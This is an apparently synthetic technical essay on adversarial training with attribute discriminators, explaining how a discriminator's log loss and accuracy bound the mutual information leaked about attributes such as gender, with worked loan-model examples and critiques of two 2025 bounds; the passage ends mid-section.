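# Adversarial Learning and Mutual Information: What a Discriminator's Success or Failure Says About Leakage in a Learned Representation

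## Adversarial training and mutual information: the background

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that what it computes carries little information about a chosen attribute of the input, such as a person's gender. (The name also covers training on deliberately misleading inputs, which is a separate subject.) Alongside the main model, the engineer trains a second model, the discriminator, to predict the attribute from the main model's internal state or output. The engineer then adjusts the main model to make those predictions worse. This should push the mutual information between the attribute and what the main model computes towards zero. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It is harder than it looks to tell how much can be inferred about it from the discriminator's success or failure.

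### A loan model

A bank's model might approve 80% of the men who apply for a loan and 40% of the women, with equal numbers of men and women applying. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) uses these figures in a toy dataset of five men and five women. On that dataset the model is perfectly accurate, because everyone it approves would repay and everyone it refuses would not. The paper's alternative model, which approves men and women at the same rate, is right in only 80% of cases. The gap in approval rates therefore comes from the data, and closing it reduces accuracy.

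Suppose the bank's model is a neural network in two parts. The encoder turns an application into a list of numbers, the representation R. A classifier then turns R into the prediction Ŷ, approve or refuse. The label Y is whether the applicant would repay, and the attribute Z (some papers write S or C) is gender. The discriminator is a separate classifier that receives R, or in some designs only Ŷ, and outputs a probability for each value of Z. The attribute leaks if R or Ŷ carries any information about Z.

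Even the decision alone gives a discriminator some information about gender. Of the ten applicants, the bank approves six (four men and two women) and refuses four (three women and one man). A well-trained discriminator would therefore assign a probability of two thirds to "man" after an approval and three quarters to "woman" after a refusal. The representation usually contains much more than the decision, such as traces of occupation or gaps in employment, so it may reveal more about gender.

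Deleting gender from the application form does not solve the problem. Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that the information can still enter through any other variable that depends on gender.

### One round of training

The discriminator's score is its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true answer, averaged over cases. If it assigns a probability of two thirds to "man" and the approved person is a man, the loss is −ln(2/3), about 0.41. If the approved person is a woman, the true answer had a probability of only one third, so the loss is 1.10. A discriminator that ignores its input and always assigns one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, in every case.

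A round begins with a random batch of past applications for which the bank knows both repayment and gender. The encoder computes R for each, the classifier computes Ŷ, and the discriminator outputs its probabilities for Z. The training program first holds the encoder fixed and moves the discriminator's weights a small step in the direction that lowers its log loss. Then it holds the discriminator fixed and moves the encoder and the classifier a small step in the direction that lowers

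L(task) − λ · L(discriminator),

where L(task) is the log loss on repayment and λ is a positive weight that the engineer chooses. Because of the minus sign, a change to the encoder that raises the discriminator's loss lowers the total. The next batch starts from a slightly different R, to which the discriminator must adapt. In designs where the discriminator receives only Ŷ, the steps are the same, with the whole predicting model in the encoder's place.

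Edwards and Storkey note that without the task loss or a similar constraint, the problem has a trivial solution, in which the encoder outputs the same vector for every applicant. That vector leaks nothing but is useless to the bank. Their own objective can also include a term for the error in reconstructing the original input from R, which keeps the representation useful for tasks that nobody has specified yet.

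Ideally, one would train the discriminator to its optimum before each encoder step. Edwards and Storkey call this unrealistic and instead alternate single steps of each, a heuristic for which they offer no guarantee of convergence. The encoder gets weak gradients (the signals that determine which way to adjust each weight) if the discriminator is too good, and uninformative ones if it is poor. They tried skipping the discriminator's updates while its accuracy was above 90%, and the encoder's updates while the discriminator's accuracy was below 60%, and found that this sometimes helped. The loss an engineer sees during training therefore comes from a discriminator that is still adapting to a changing representation.

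Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, combined the two steps by putting a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. Neural-network software trains a model by sending gradients backwards from the losses to the earlier layers, so if the discriminator were attached directly to the encoder, ordinary training would improve both together and the encoder would make Z easier to predict. The gradient-reversal layer passes R on unchanged in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. A single run of ordinary gradient descent then updates the discriminator's weights to lower its loss and the encoder's weights to raise that loss. The layer has no trainable weights and takes a few lines of code.

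When the weight λ is zero, the discriminator measures leakage without affecting the encoder. As λ grows, the bank gives up more accuracy on repayment for less leakage. Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ from 0 to 1 during training, because the discriminator's gradients are mostly noise early on. They used the formula λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed, so λ reaches 0.99 by the halfway point. λ also has a practical upper limit. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tried values between 0.5 and 5 on Twitter messages. Above 5, training on the main task became so unstable that accuracy never rose past 50%, chance level for their two-way tasks.

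### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before one has observed anything else. For an attribute Z with probabilities P(z),

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z),

where the sum runs over the possible values. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, natural logarithms in nats. Entropy is zero when one value is certain. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, shows that for k possible values it is largest, at log k, when all are equally likely. The bank has two equally large groups, so H(Z) = log 2, which is 1 bit or 0.693 nats. The second figure is also what the discriminator pays for always answering one half. If 90% of applicants were men, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, and there would be less to leak in the first place.

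Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who has seen R:

H(Z | R) = −Σ P(r) Σ P(z | r) log P(z | r).

The outer sum runs over values of R and the inner one over values of Z. (R is usually a vector of real numbers, in which case an integral replaces the outer sum.) Seeing R can never raise the average uncertainty about Z, but a particular observation can raise it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives an example. Two fair coins are tossed, and X is 1 if at least one of them lands heads. X is then 1 with probability three quarters, and its entropy is 0.81 bits. Learning that the first coin came up tails raises the uncertainty about X to one bit, while learning that it came up heads reduces it to zero, so the average after seeing the first coin is half a bit.

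Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies,

I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

or the average reduction in uncertainty about Z that comes from seeing R. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when R and Z are independent. In the loan example it cannot exceed 1 bit, since there is only 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. It is also an average over applicants, so a small value can hide a serious leak. If R gave away the gender of one randomly chosen applicant in a hundred with certainty and carried no information about the rest, the mutual information would be 0.01 bits. And it does not depend on how the encoder writes the information down. Any reversible scrambling of R leaves it unchanged, although the scrambling may well defeat a simple discriminator.

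There is a second way to write the same quantity. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and it is not symmetric: swapping P and Q generally changes the value. Witten motivates it with a scientist who believes Q while the data really come from P. After N observations, the probability of such data under Q has shrunk to roughly 2 to the power −N·D(P‖Q), with D in bits, so the divergence is the rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong hypothesis. Now let the wrong hypothesis be that representation and attribute are unrelated. Its distribution is the product P(R)P(Z), the true one is the joint distribution P(R,Z), and the divergence between them is the mutual information:

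I(R;Z) = D(P(R,Z) ‖ P(R)P(Z)).

This form connects mutual information to classification. A discriminator that predicts Z from R uses the difference between those two distributions, and its lowest possible log loss equals H(Z | R).

One more result does much of the work in this literature. The data-processing inequality holds that no computation on R can add information about Z. If someone computes Ŷ from R alone, with or without extra randomness, then

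I(Ŷ;Z) ≤ I(R;Z).

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, call the data processing inequality arguably the central pillar of their subject, and its proof is short. The information that the pair (R, Ŷ) carries about Z equals what R carries plus whatever Ŷ adds once R is known. Ŷ adds nothing, because it is computed from R alone. The same total also equals what Ŷ carries plus whatever R adds once Ŷ is known, which cannot be negative. So Ŷ carries at most as much information about Z as R does.

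For the bank, a limit on the leakage in R therefore also applies to anyone who later builds on R, whatever method they use. The limit no longer holds once a user combines R with other data, such as postcodes. It also limits only information. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) points out that the inequality alone implies nothing about the gap in approval rates, which requires a further theorem.

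### Who trained against an attribute classifier, and why

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 trained a network so that no component of its representation could be predicted from the others, a principle he called predictability minimization. Current work began in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues trained an image generator against a discriminator that separates real images from generated ones.

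Ganin and Lempitsky worked on a different problem, domain adaptation. Labelled training data often come from one source (synthetic images, say) while the model must work on another. Here Z is the dataset an example came from. In one of their tests, the labelled data were handwritten digits on a plain background, and the target was the same kind of digit blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained only on the plain digits classified 57% of the target images correctly, and adversarial training raised this to 81%. A network trained on labelled target images reached 99%. The method failed when the labelled data were the plain digits and the target was photographed house numbers.

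*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the longer version of this work, gives the theoretical motive. An older theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounds the error on the target domain by the error on the source domain plus a measure of how well classifiers of a given class can tell the two domains apart, plus terms for sample size and for how well any single classifier could do on both. Mutual information does not appear in that bound. For domain adaptation it is enough, in effect, that classifiers of the given class fail to tell the domains apart, and accuracy on the target shows whether the method has worked.

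Edwards and Storkey applied the method to fairness and privacy, where the goal is the absence of information. They trained encoders to hide gender in census records and race in hospital records, and in a separate experiment removed surnames printed over photographs of faces. They also saw an advantage in letting one party clean the representation and another build predictors on it. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) still pursues that aim, seeking a guarantee that covers every possible later model. This use draws a much stronger conclusion from the discriminator's failure than better accuracy on a second dataset. Edwards and Storkey write that minimising the adversary's performance ensures "little or no information" about the attribute in the representation.

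Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, moved the discriminator to the end of the model, where it receives only the predicted probabilities and, for some fairness criteria, the true label. In a small artificial example, the inputs were the attribute itself and a noisy measurement correlated with it. An ordinary model gave each a weight of 0.7. After adversarial training, the measurement had a weight of 0.6 and the attribute −0.6, so the model was using the attribute to cancel its own trace in the measurement, a trace that deleting the attribute would have left in place.

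Zhang and colleagues also changed the update rule. Before each step, they remove the component of the task gradient that lies along the discriminator's gradient, so that training on the task does not accidentally help the discriminator. Roh and colleagues, who built on the method two years later, left this correction out because it made their training less stable.

By 2018, researchers had used a discriminator performing close to chance as evidence for claims of quite different strength, and no single kind of study can settle which of them it supports. A proof can establish what the log loss of the best possible discriminator means, but not how close a real one came to being the best. Finding that out requires attacking the finished model, as Elazar and Goldberg did when they trained a new classifier on the output of an encoder whose own discriminator had fallen to chance. The result of an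 attack can't be checked against a true value, so other researchers test their estimates on artificial data whose mutual information they know in advance. Judging whether adversarial training is worth the trouble requires comparing it with other ways of removing dependence.

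## The proof that the best discriminator's loss gives the mutual information

Roh and colleagues proved that if one takes the lowest log loss any discriminator could reach on a model's predictions and subtracts it from the entropy of the attribute, the result is exactly the mutual information between the two. This is Theorem 1 of FR-Train, their method for training a classifier that is fair and also withstands tampering with its training labels. In symbols,

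I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Z) + max E[log q(Z | Ŷ)].

Here q is a discriminator, and q(z | ŷ) is the probability it assigns to attribute value z when the prediction is ŷ. E is the average over the whole population of cases. The maximum is over every rule for turning a prediction into probabilities that sum to one, even if no real network could represent that rule. The quantity inside the maximum is minus the log loss, so the discriminator that maximises it has the lowest loss.

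Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer had already proved the core of the result in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* (2016). Simulations in particle physics depend on quantities that nobody knows exactly, and physicists want classifiers whose output does not vary with those quantities. Louppe et al. treated such a quantity as the attribute Z, trained a discriminator to predict it from the classifier's output, and showed that the best discriminator's loss equals H(Z | Ŷ). Their result also covers continuous attributes.

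### Splitting the loss in two

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a discriminator q receives the prediction ŷ for a case whose true attribute is z. Its loss on that case is −log q(z | ŷ). Multiplying and dividing by the true posterior probability P(z | ŷ) inside the logarithm changes nothing, and gives

−log q(z | ŷ) = −log P(z | ŷ) + log (P(z | ŷ) / q(z | ŷ)).

Now average both sides over all cases. The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy H(Z | Ŷ), by definition. The second becomes a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the discriminator's output, averaged over the predictions:

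loss(q) = H(Z | Ŷ) + gap(q), where gap(q) = Σ P(ŷ) D(P(Z | ŷ) ‖ q(Z | ŷ)).

The entropy term is the same for every discriminator. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only if q outputs the true posterior for every prediction that occurs. So the Bayes-optimal discriminator has the lowest loss, and that loss is H(Z | Ŷ). Subtracting both sides from H(Z) gives the theorem, together with something more useful:

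H(Z) − loss(q) = I(Z;Ŷ) − gap(q).

An engineer can estimate the left-hand side for any discriminator. Its population average equals the true mutual information minus the gap, so it never exceeds the true mutual information.

Roh and colleagues instead maximise E[log q(Z | Ŷ)] with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding a maximum under constraints. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to one for each prediction. Setting the derivatives to zero gives q(z | ŷ) = P(z)P(ŷ | z)/P(ŷ), which is the true posterior by Bayes' rule, and putting this back into the objective gives the mutual information. They write that the hard part was designing an optimisation problem with the right answer, which they did by "guess-&-check". Their derivation identifies the best discriminator but does not show how far off the others are. Splitting the loss shows this for every discriminator,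 and *Connecting Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2025) uses the same split to quantify how much an imperfect discriminator loosens its own bound.

The argument also holds when the representation R replaces the prediction Ŷ, except that the sum over predictions becomes an integral over vectors. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) proves for this case that, with the encoder fixed, the best discriminator outputs the true posterior of the attribute given the representation. But the discriminator has more to learn. The true posterior consists of two numbers for the bank's approve-or-refuse decision, while for a representation of several hundred real numbers it is a function of several hundred variables and may be very irregular.

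### The loan model in numbers

If the bank's ten applicants stand for the whole population, the true posterior for "man" is 2/3 after an approval and 1/4 after a refusal. The entropy of a 2/3 to 1/3 split is 0.637 nats and that of a 1/4 to 3/4 split is 0.562. Approvals make up 60% of the decisions, so the best possible log loss is

0.6 × 0.637 + 0.4 × 0.562 = 0.607 nats.

The attribute's entropy is 0.693 nats, so the decision carries 0.086 nats (0.125 bits) of information about gender. By the data-processing inequality, the representation the bank used to compute the decision carries at least as much.

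A cruder discriminator might shift its probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, assigning "man" a probability of 0.6 after an approval and 0.4 after a refusal. Its loss is 0.632, so the estimate of the mutual information is only 0.061 nats, which is 0.026 too low (the figures are rounded separately). This gap is the weighted average of the divergences between the true probabilities and the discriminator's. The divergence is 0.009 after an approval, where the true probability is 2/3, and 0.050 after a refusal, where it is 1/4. Refusals account for more than three quarters of the gap.

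An overconfident discriminator does worse still:

| Probability of "man" after approval / refusal | Log loss (nats) | Estimated information | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.086 | 50% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.632 | 0.061 | 0.026 | 70% |
| 2/3, 1/4 (the true posterior) | 0.607 | 0.086 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.765 | −0.071 | 0.158 | 70% |

The discriminator in the last row has a higher loss than one that ignores its input, and its estimate of the mutual information is negative, which is impossible for the true value. Yet it predicts gender correctly in seven cases out of ten, as often as the Bayes-optimal discriminator. A log loss at or above H(Z) can therefore come from badly chosen probabilities even when the discriminator has found the leak. Anyone who looks only at the loss would miss the leak, and checking the accuracy as well takes little extra work.

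Roh and colleagues extend the theorem to a discriminator that also receives the true label Y. The best log loss is then H(Z | Ŷ,Y), and the baseline is H(Z | Y), the uncertainty about the attribute once the label is known. The baseline minus the best loss is the information about the attribute that the prediction adds to the label. The bank's model is perfectly accurate, so its decision always matches the label. The best loss and the baseline are therefore both 0.607, and the measured leakage is zero, compared with 0.086 nats when the discriminator doesn't receive the label. Interpreting a discriminator's loss requires knowing what inputs it received.

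### Generative adversarial networks as a special case

An earlier result of the same kind concerns image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained their discriminator to output the probability D(x) that an image x is real and not generated. The discriminator maximises

V = E[log D(x)] over real images + E[log(1 − D(x))] over generated ones.

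To see how this relates to mutual information, imagine tossing a fair coin and showing the discriminator a real image if it lands heads and a generated one if it lands tails. The attribute Z is the flag "real or generated", whose entropy is log 2. Each kind of image comes up half the time, so the discriminator's log loss is −V/2. Its lowest possible value is the conditional entropy of the flag given the image, which is log 2 − I(X;Z), where X is the image. Multiplying by −2 gives the highest possible value of V:

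max V = 2·I(X;Z) − log 4.

Goodfellow and colleagues arrived at the same number without mentioning mutual information. They showed that the best discriminator outputs p(x)/(p(x) + g(x)), where p and g are the probability densities of real and generated images. Substituting this into V, they obtained twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, minus log 4. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their even mixture M = (P + Q)/2:

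JS(P,Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M).

Comparing the two expressions for max V shows that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mutual information between the sample and the flag. It is zero when the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, and the best discriminator then outputs one half for every image. It reaches its maximum of log 2 when the two distributions do not overlap. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the best discriminator in that case identifies the origin of every sample without error.

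This gives a second way to compute the leak in the loan example, without posteriors. The approval rate is 80% for men, 40% for women and 60% for the mixture. The divergence from the mixture is 0.092 nats for men and 0.081 for women, and the average is 0.086, as before. When there are more than two groups, or the groups differ in size, we weight each divergence by its group's share of the population, and the weighted average is a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. Roh and colleagues use this quantity in the last step of their proof. They also apply the identity to a second discriminator, which separates training examples, with the model's predictions attached, from a small set of examples with trustworthy labels.

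The weights depend on how the engineer samples. In domain adaptation, for instance, if half of every batch comes from each dataset, the discriminator's loss measures information about a dataset label that takes each value with probability one half, even if one dataset is a hundred times larger than the other.

A discriminator short of the optimum gives too low a value here as well. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that the generator is then minimising a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals the divergence only if the discriminator is optimal. (Pushing down a lower bound causes trouble of its own during training.)

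### From accuracy to information

Many papers report the discriminator's accuracy rather than its log loss. Accuracy gives only lower and upper bounds on the mutual information, and the lower bound requires much weaker assumptions than the upper bound.

Take an attribute with two equally common values, so that H(Z) is 1 bit, and a classifier that guesses it from R with error rate e. Write h(e) for the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability e. The lower limit follows from Fano's inequality, which dates from the 1950s. Once one knows the classifier's guess, the only remaining uncertainty about Z is whether the guess was wrong, and that is worth at most h(e) bits. Knowing R itself leaves no more uncertainty than knowing a guess computed from R. Hence H(Z | R) ≤ h(e), and

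I(R;Z) ≥ 1 − h(e).

This argument holds for any classifier, even one that is badly trained, far too small or just a rule somebody made up. A classifier that is right only 30% of the time demonstrates as much leakage as one that is right 70% of the time, because its answers can be reversed.

For the upper limit, suppose that the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it always guesses the more probable value. If the true posterior for some representation is p, its error there is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The entropy h(p) is never less than twice that smaller number. (The two are equal at p = 0, ½ and 1, and the entropy curve bulges above the straight lines in between.) Averaging over representations gives H(Z | R) ≥ 2e, and therefore

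I(R;Z) ≤ 1 − 2e.

*A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (Hu and Xing, 2013) traces this second inequality to V. A. Kovalevskij in 1965, with several independent rediscoveries over the next five years.

The best guess of gender from the bank's decision is "man" after an approval and "woman" after a refusal, which is right for seven applicants in ten. With e = 0.3, the limits are

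0.119 ≤ 0.125 ≤ 0.4 bits,

and the true value lies close to the bottom. It would lie exactly at the bottom if every decision left the same 70% to 30% odds, and the actual odds of 2/3 and 3/4 are not far from that. The top corresponds to a very different kind of leak with the same accuracy. If R revealed gender outright for 40% of applicants and nothing about the other 60%, the best classifier would be right about all of the former and half of the latter, again 70%, but the information would be 0.4 bits. The relative uncertainty grows as accuracy approaches chance. At 55%, the limits are 0.007 and 0.1 bits, a factor of about fourteen.

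The upper limit applies only to an optimal classifier. A discriminator that always answers "man" is wrong half the time, and putting e = 0.5 into the formula would give zero information, whatever R contains. Hu and Xing find that Fano's bound holds for any type of error, while the error of a non-optimal classifier can lie above Kovalevskij's limit. Hu's earlier *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives an example of a classifier with an error of 0.514, although a Bayes-optimal classifier of a two-valued attribute cannot exceed 0.5. So if a trained discriminator performs at chance, only the lower limit still applies, and at e = 0.5 it reduces to I(R;Z) ≥ 0, which is true of any representation.

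### Leaks that leave accuracy unchanged

When an attribute is rare, even the accuracy of the Bayes-optimal discriminator can fail to reveal a leak. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 applicants have a disability, and that the representation divides the applicants into two groups. In the first group, 60 of 200 applicants have a disability (30%). In the second, 40 of 800 do (5%). The representation leaks information about disability, since the rate is six times higher in the first group. But "no disability" is the more probable answer in both groups, so the optimal discriminator gives that answer for everyone and is right 90% of the time, the same as it would be without the representation.

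The log loss does reflect the difference. The entropy of the attribute is 0.469 bits. Given the representation, it falls to 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits, so the mutual information is 0.064 bits, or about 14% of the attribute's entropy. This is a slightly larger share than in the loan example, where the discriminator's accuracy rose from 50% to 70%.

A much larger leak could go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose that all 100 applicants with a disability were among the 200 of the first kind. An applicant of the second kind would then have no disability, and one of the first kind would have a 50% chance of having one. The best accuracy would still be 90%, but the information would be 0.269 bits, which is more than half of the total and the most possible at that accuracy. Hu and Xing derive limits that take the size of the smaller group into account, and this case lies exactly on their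 boundary.

It helps to reweight the cases so that both values of the attribute count equally. In the first version of the example, the representation puts 60% of the applicants with a disability in the first group, and 16% of the others. A classifier that predicts "disability" for the first group and "no disability" for the second would score 72% on a balanced sample, where chance is 50%. Whether a representation appears to leak can therefore depend on whether we use plain or balanced accuracy.

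### Two recent upper bounds

A fairness or safety claim needs an upper bound on leakage. Two papers from 2025 derive one from a discriminator's accuracy, but both assume that the discriminator is Bayes-optimal and contain errors that would remain even if it were.

Sha, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FAST-CAD*, train a system to diagnose strokes from video and sound, with discriminators for the patient's age, gender and posture. Their Lemma 3 concerns a discriminator with accuracy 0.5 + ε. With k groups, it bounds the information in the representation by

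2ε² log k + H(Z)(ε + O(ε²)),

where O(ε²) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as ε². The statement of the lemma does not require the discriminator to be optimal. The proof, however, assumes that it guesses according to the true posterior, and without that assumption the result is false: a discriminator that ignores its input has ε = 0, and the bound would then be zero for every representation.

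The bound fails for the Bayes-optimal discriminator too. Let R reveal a balanced two-valued attribute with probability 2ε and otherwise nothing. The best accuracy is 0.5 + ε, and the information is 2ε bits. The lemma's bound in bits is ε plus terms of order ε², so for small ε the true value is about twice the supposed maximum. The proof misuses Pinsker's inequality, which guarantees that two distributions with a small Kullback-Leibler divergence are hard to tell apart. The proof requires the converse, that distributions which are hard to tell apart have a correspondingly small divergence, and Pinsker's inequality does not guarantee this. For a balanced two-valued attribute, the correct upper limit is Kovalevskij's, which here is 1 − 2(0.5 − ε) = 2ε bits.

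Sha and colleagues also trained new classifiers to guess gender from the finished representation. They took the classifiers' 50.0% accuracy as confirmation that training had minimised the mutual information. But 59.8% of the simulated patients in the dataset are male. Unless the evaluation gave both genders equal weight, a classifier that always answered "male" would have been more accurate, so 50.0% could not be the accuracy of an optimal discriminator.

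Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, want to make an image generator unable to produce a given concept, such as a celebrity's face. The attribute is whether the user's prompt contained the concept, and the discriminator tries to infer this from the image. Their Theorem 3.2 explicitly assumes that the discriminator is Bayes-optimal. It bounds the information by log 2 minus the average entropy of the discriminator's output, and concludes that there is no leakage if the discriminator's accuracy is 0.5. Both claims are correct under that assumption, because an optimal discriminator has an accuracy of 0.5 only if its posterior is one half for every image. The second claim would fail if 0.5 were replaced by "chance" in the sense of a rare concept's base rate, as the disability example shows.

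The paper's later Theorem 4.2 gives the bound I ≤ log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the optimal error rate. For a perfect discriminator, with e = 0, the formula gives zero leakage, even though the image reveals the attribute completely. As e approaches one half, the bound goes to infinity, although according to the accompanying text leakage vanishes there. The proof bases this upper bound on Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the information.

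Fu and colleagues then try to drop the assumption of an ideal discriminator. They cite a standard result from learning theory to argue that, with a large enough sample, a trained discriminator's error on that sample must be close to the Bayes-optimal error, so an observed error near 50% implies negligible leakage. Results of that type relate a classifier's error on the sample to its error on the population. They can also show that training came close to the best classifier in a given class, but they do not bound how much worse that classifier is than the best possible one. A discriminator too simple to detect the concept would have an error near 50% on any amount of data.

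### From the ideal discriminator to a trained one

The same problem arises in applying the theorem to any trained network, because an engineer observes only the log loss, which is the sum of H(Z | R) and the gap. If a discriminator for gender settles at 0.693 nats, the conditional entropy may be 0.693 and the gap zero, in which case nothing leaks. But the conditional entropy may also be zero and the gap 0.693, in which case R determines gender completely. The proof gives no way to tell which is true. A loss clearly below 0.693 does establish leakage, however poor the discriminator is, because the gap cannot be negative.

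Even that conclusion holds only for averages over the population, and a real calculation uses a sample. Roh and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the training data and justify this for a "sufficiently large" number of examples. On a small sample, an unrestricted discriminator can memorise the examples. If each of the bank's ten applicants has a different representation, some rule maps each vector to the correct gender and has zero loss on those ten. That would suggest a full bit of leakage even if the vectors were random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues give two reasons for not training the discriminator to its optimum at every step: this overfitting and the amount of computation required.

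The remedy is to measure the loss on new applicants, who were not used to train the discriminator. Their average loss is an unbiased estimate of the discriminator's true loss, but it still varies from sample to sample. For the best discriminator in the loan example, the standard error with 100 new applicants is about 0.04 nats, nearly half the size of the leak. With 1,000, it falls to about 0.012 nats.

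The theorem also treats the encoder as fixed, whereas adversarial training keeps changing it. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to the right distribution if the discriminator reaches its optimum before every update and the updates act directly on the generator's distribution. In practice the updates act on a network's weights, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that such networks lack theoretical guarantees. Louppe and colleagues write that convergence with a finite number of discriminator steps per round "remains to be proven".

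The toy experiment by Louppe and colleagues shows how a direct check can make up for the missing proof. They trained a classifier to separate two clouds of points in the plane, where the position of one cloud depended on an unknown Z with a standard normal distribution. During adversarial training, the discriminator's loss rose towards 1.419 nats, the entropy of Z. The loss alone could not show whether the classifier's output had become nearly independent of Z or the discriminator had stopped keeping up with the classifier. Louppe and colleagues therefore also plotted the distribution of the output for three values of Z. The three curves differed widely before adversarial training and almost coincided afterwards, with a small dependence remaining. This check was possible because the classifier's output is a single number between 0 and 1, and because they could set Z to any value in a simulation.

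## Why minimising a discriminator's estimate is harder than maximising it

Louppe and colleagues trained their classifier to raise a discriminator's loss because they wanted the classifier's output to carry less information. Other methods use the same kind of loss to make an output carry more. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) trains an image generator to produce pictures from which a second network can recover a code that the generator received as input. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does both, replacing each voice recording or photograph with another one chosen to hide private attributes and preserve useful ones.

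| Method | First variable | Second variable | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | Image | Flag: real or generated | Minimise |
| Domain adaptation | Representation | Dataset the example came from | Minimise |
| Fair prediction | Prediction | Attribute | Minimise |
| FR-Train, second discriminator | Training example with the model's prediction, or clean example with its label | Flag: training or clean | Minimise |
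| InfoGAN | Generated image | Code given to the generator | Maximise |
| PASS | Released data | Private attributes | Minimise |
| PASS | Released data | Useful attributes, original data | Maximise |

FR-Train's second discriminator is there to counter tampering with the training labels. In one test, Roh and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training data. The discriminator receives a triple W, made up of a person's features, attribute and label. W comes either from the small validation set with trustworthy labels or from the training data, and in the second case the model's prediction takes the place of the label. Let V be the flag that records the source. Theorem 2 then has the same form as Theorem 1:

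I(V;W) = H(V) + max E[log q(V | W)].

A model that has learned the flipped labels makes predictions that conflict with the clean labels, and the discriminator can use this conflict to identify the source. The full objective is L(task) + λ₁·I(Z;Ŷ) + λ₂·I(V;W), where the two discriminators estimate the mutual information terms. However, the model controls only its own predictions, so if the people in the training data differ from those in the validation set, the features alone reveal V, and no model can bring I(V;W) to zero.

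The mixed objective in PASS is to minimise

Σ I(X′;Z) − λ Σ I(X′;U) − μ I(X′;X),

where X is the original data, X′ the released data, Z a private attribute and U a useful one. A classifier can confirm by its success that the useful information survived, but its failure cannot confirm that the private information is gone.

### Raising a lower bound

The rule that a discriminator's estimate never exceeds the true mutual information is known as the Barber-Agakov bound, after David Barber and Felix Agakov, who published it in 2003:

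I(R;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(Z | R)].

The "IM" in their paper's title, *The IM Algorithm*, stands for information maximisation. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) describes treating the map from Z to R as an encoder and q as a decoder, and adjusting them in turn to raise the bound. The bound can rise because R carries more information or because q has become a better decoder. Either way, a bound of 2 nats guarantees at least 2 nats of information.

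InfoGAN shows how strong this guarantee can be. An ordinary generator turns random noise into images, and if it is also given a code, nothing in its objective stops it from ignoring that code. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a network Q to predict the code from the image, and adjusted both Q and the generator to raise the bound. In a test on handwritten digits, the code had ten equally likely values, so its entropy was ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. The bound quickly rose to 2.30. Since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the code, the true value must also have been 2.30. The argument doesn't assume that Q is a good network, because reaching 2.30 shows that it was good enough. Memorisation isn't a concern either, because the generator can produce unlimited new pairs of codes and images.

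The same experiment included an ordinary generative adversarial network, with a Q that was trained to predict the code but had no influence on the generator. Chen and colleagues concluded that this network's images carried little information about the code. That conclusion required them to assume that Q, as an expressive neural network, came reasonably close to the true posterior.

### An encoder that inverts a bit

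Adversarial training lowers the discriminator's estimate of mutual information. The encoder can do this by removing information or by widening the gap between the discriminator's predictions and the true posterior.

Suppose that the attribute has two equally common values, 0 and 1, and that the representation is a single bit that matches the attribute 90% of the time. The Bayes-optimal discriminator assigns a probability of 0.9 to the value that the bit shows. Its loss is 0.325 nats, and its estimate of the mutual information is correct at 0.368. Now hold this discriminator fixed and let the encoder change:

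| New representation | Old discriminator's loss | Its estimate | True information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| A coin toss | 1.204 | −0.511 | 0 |
| The inverted bit | 2.083 | −1.390 | 0.368 |

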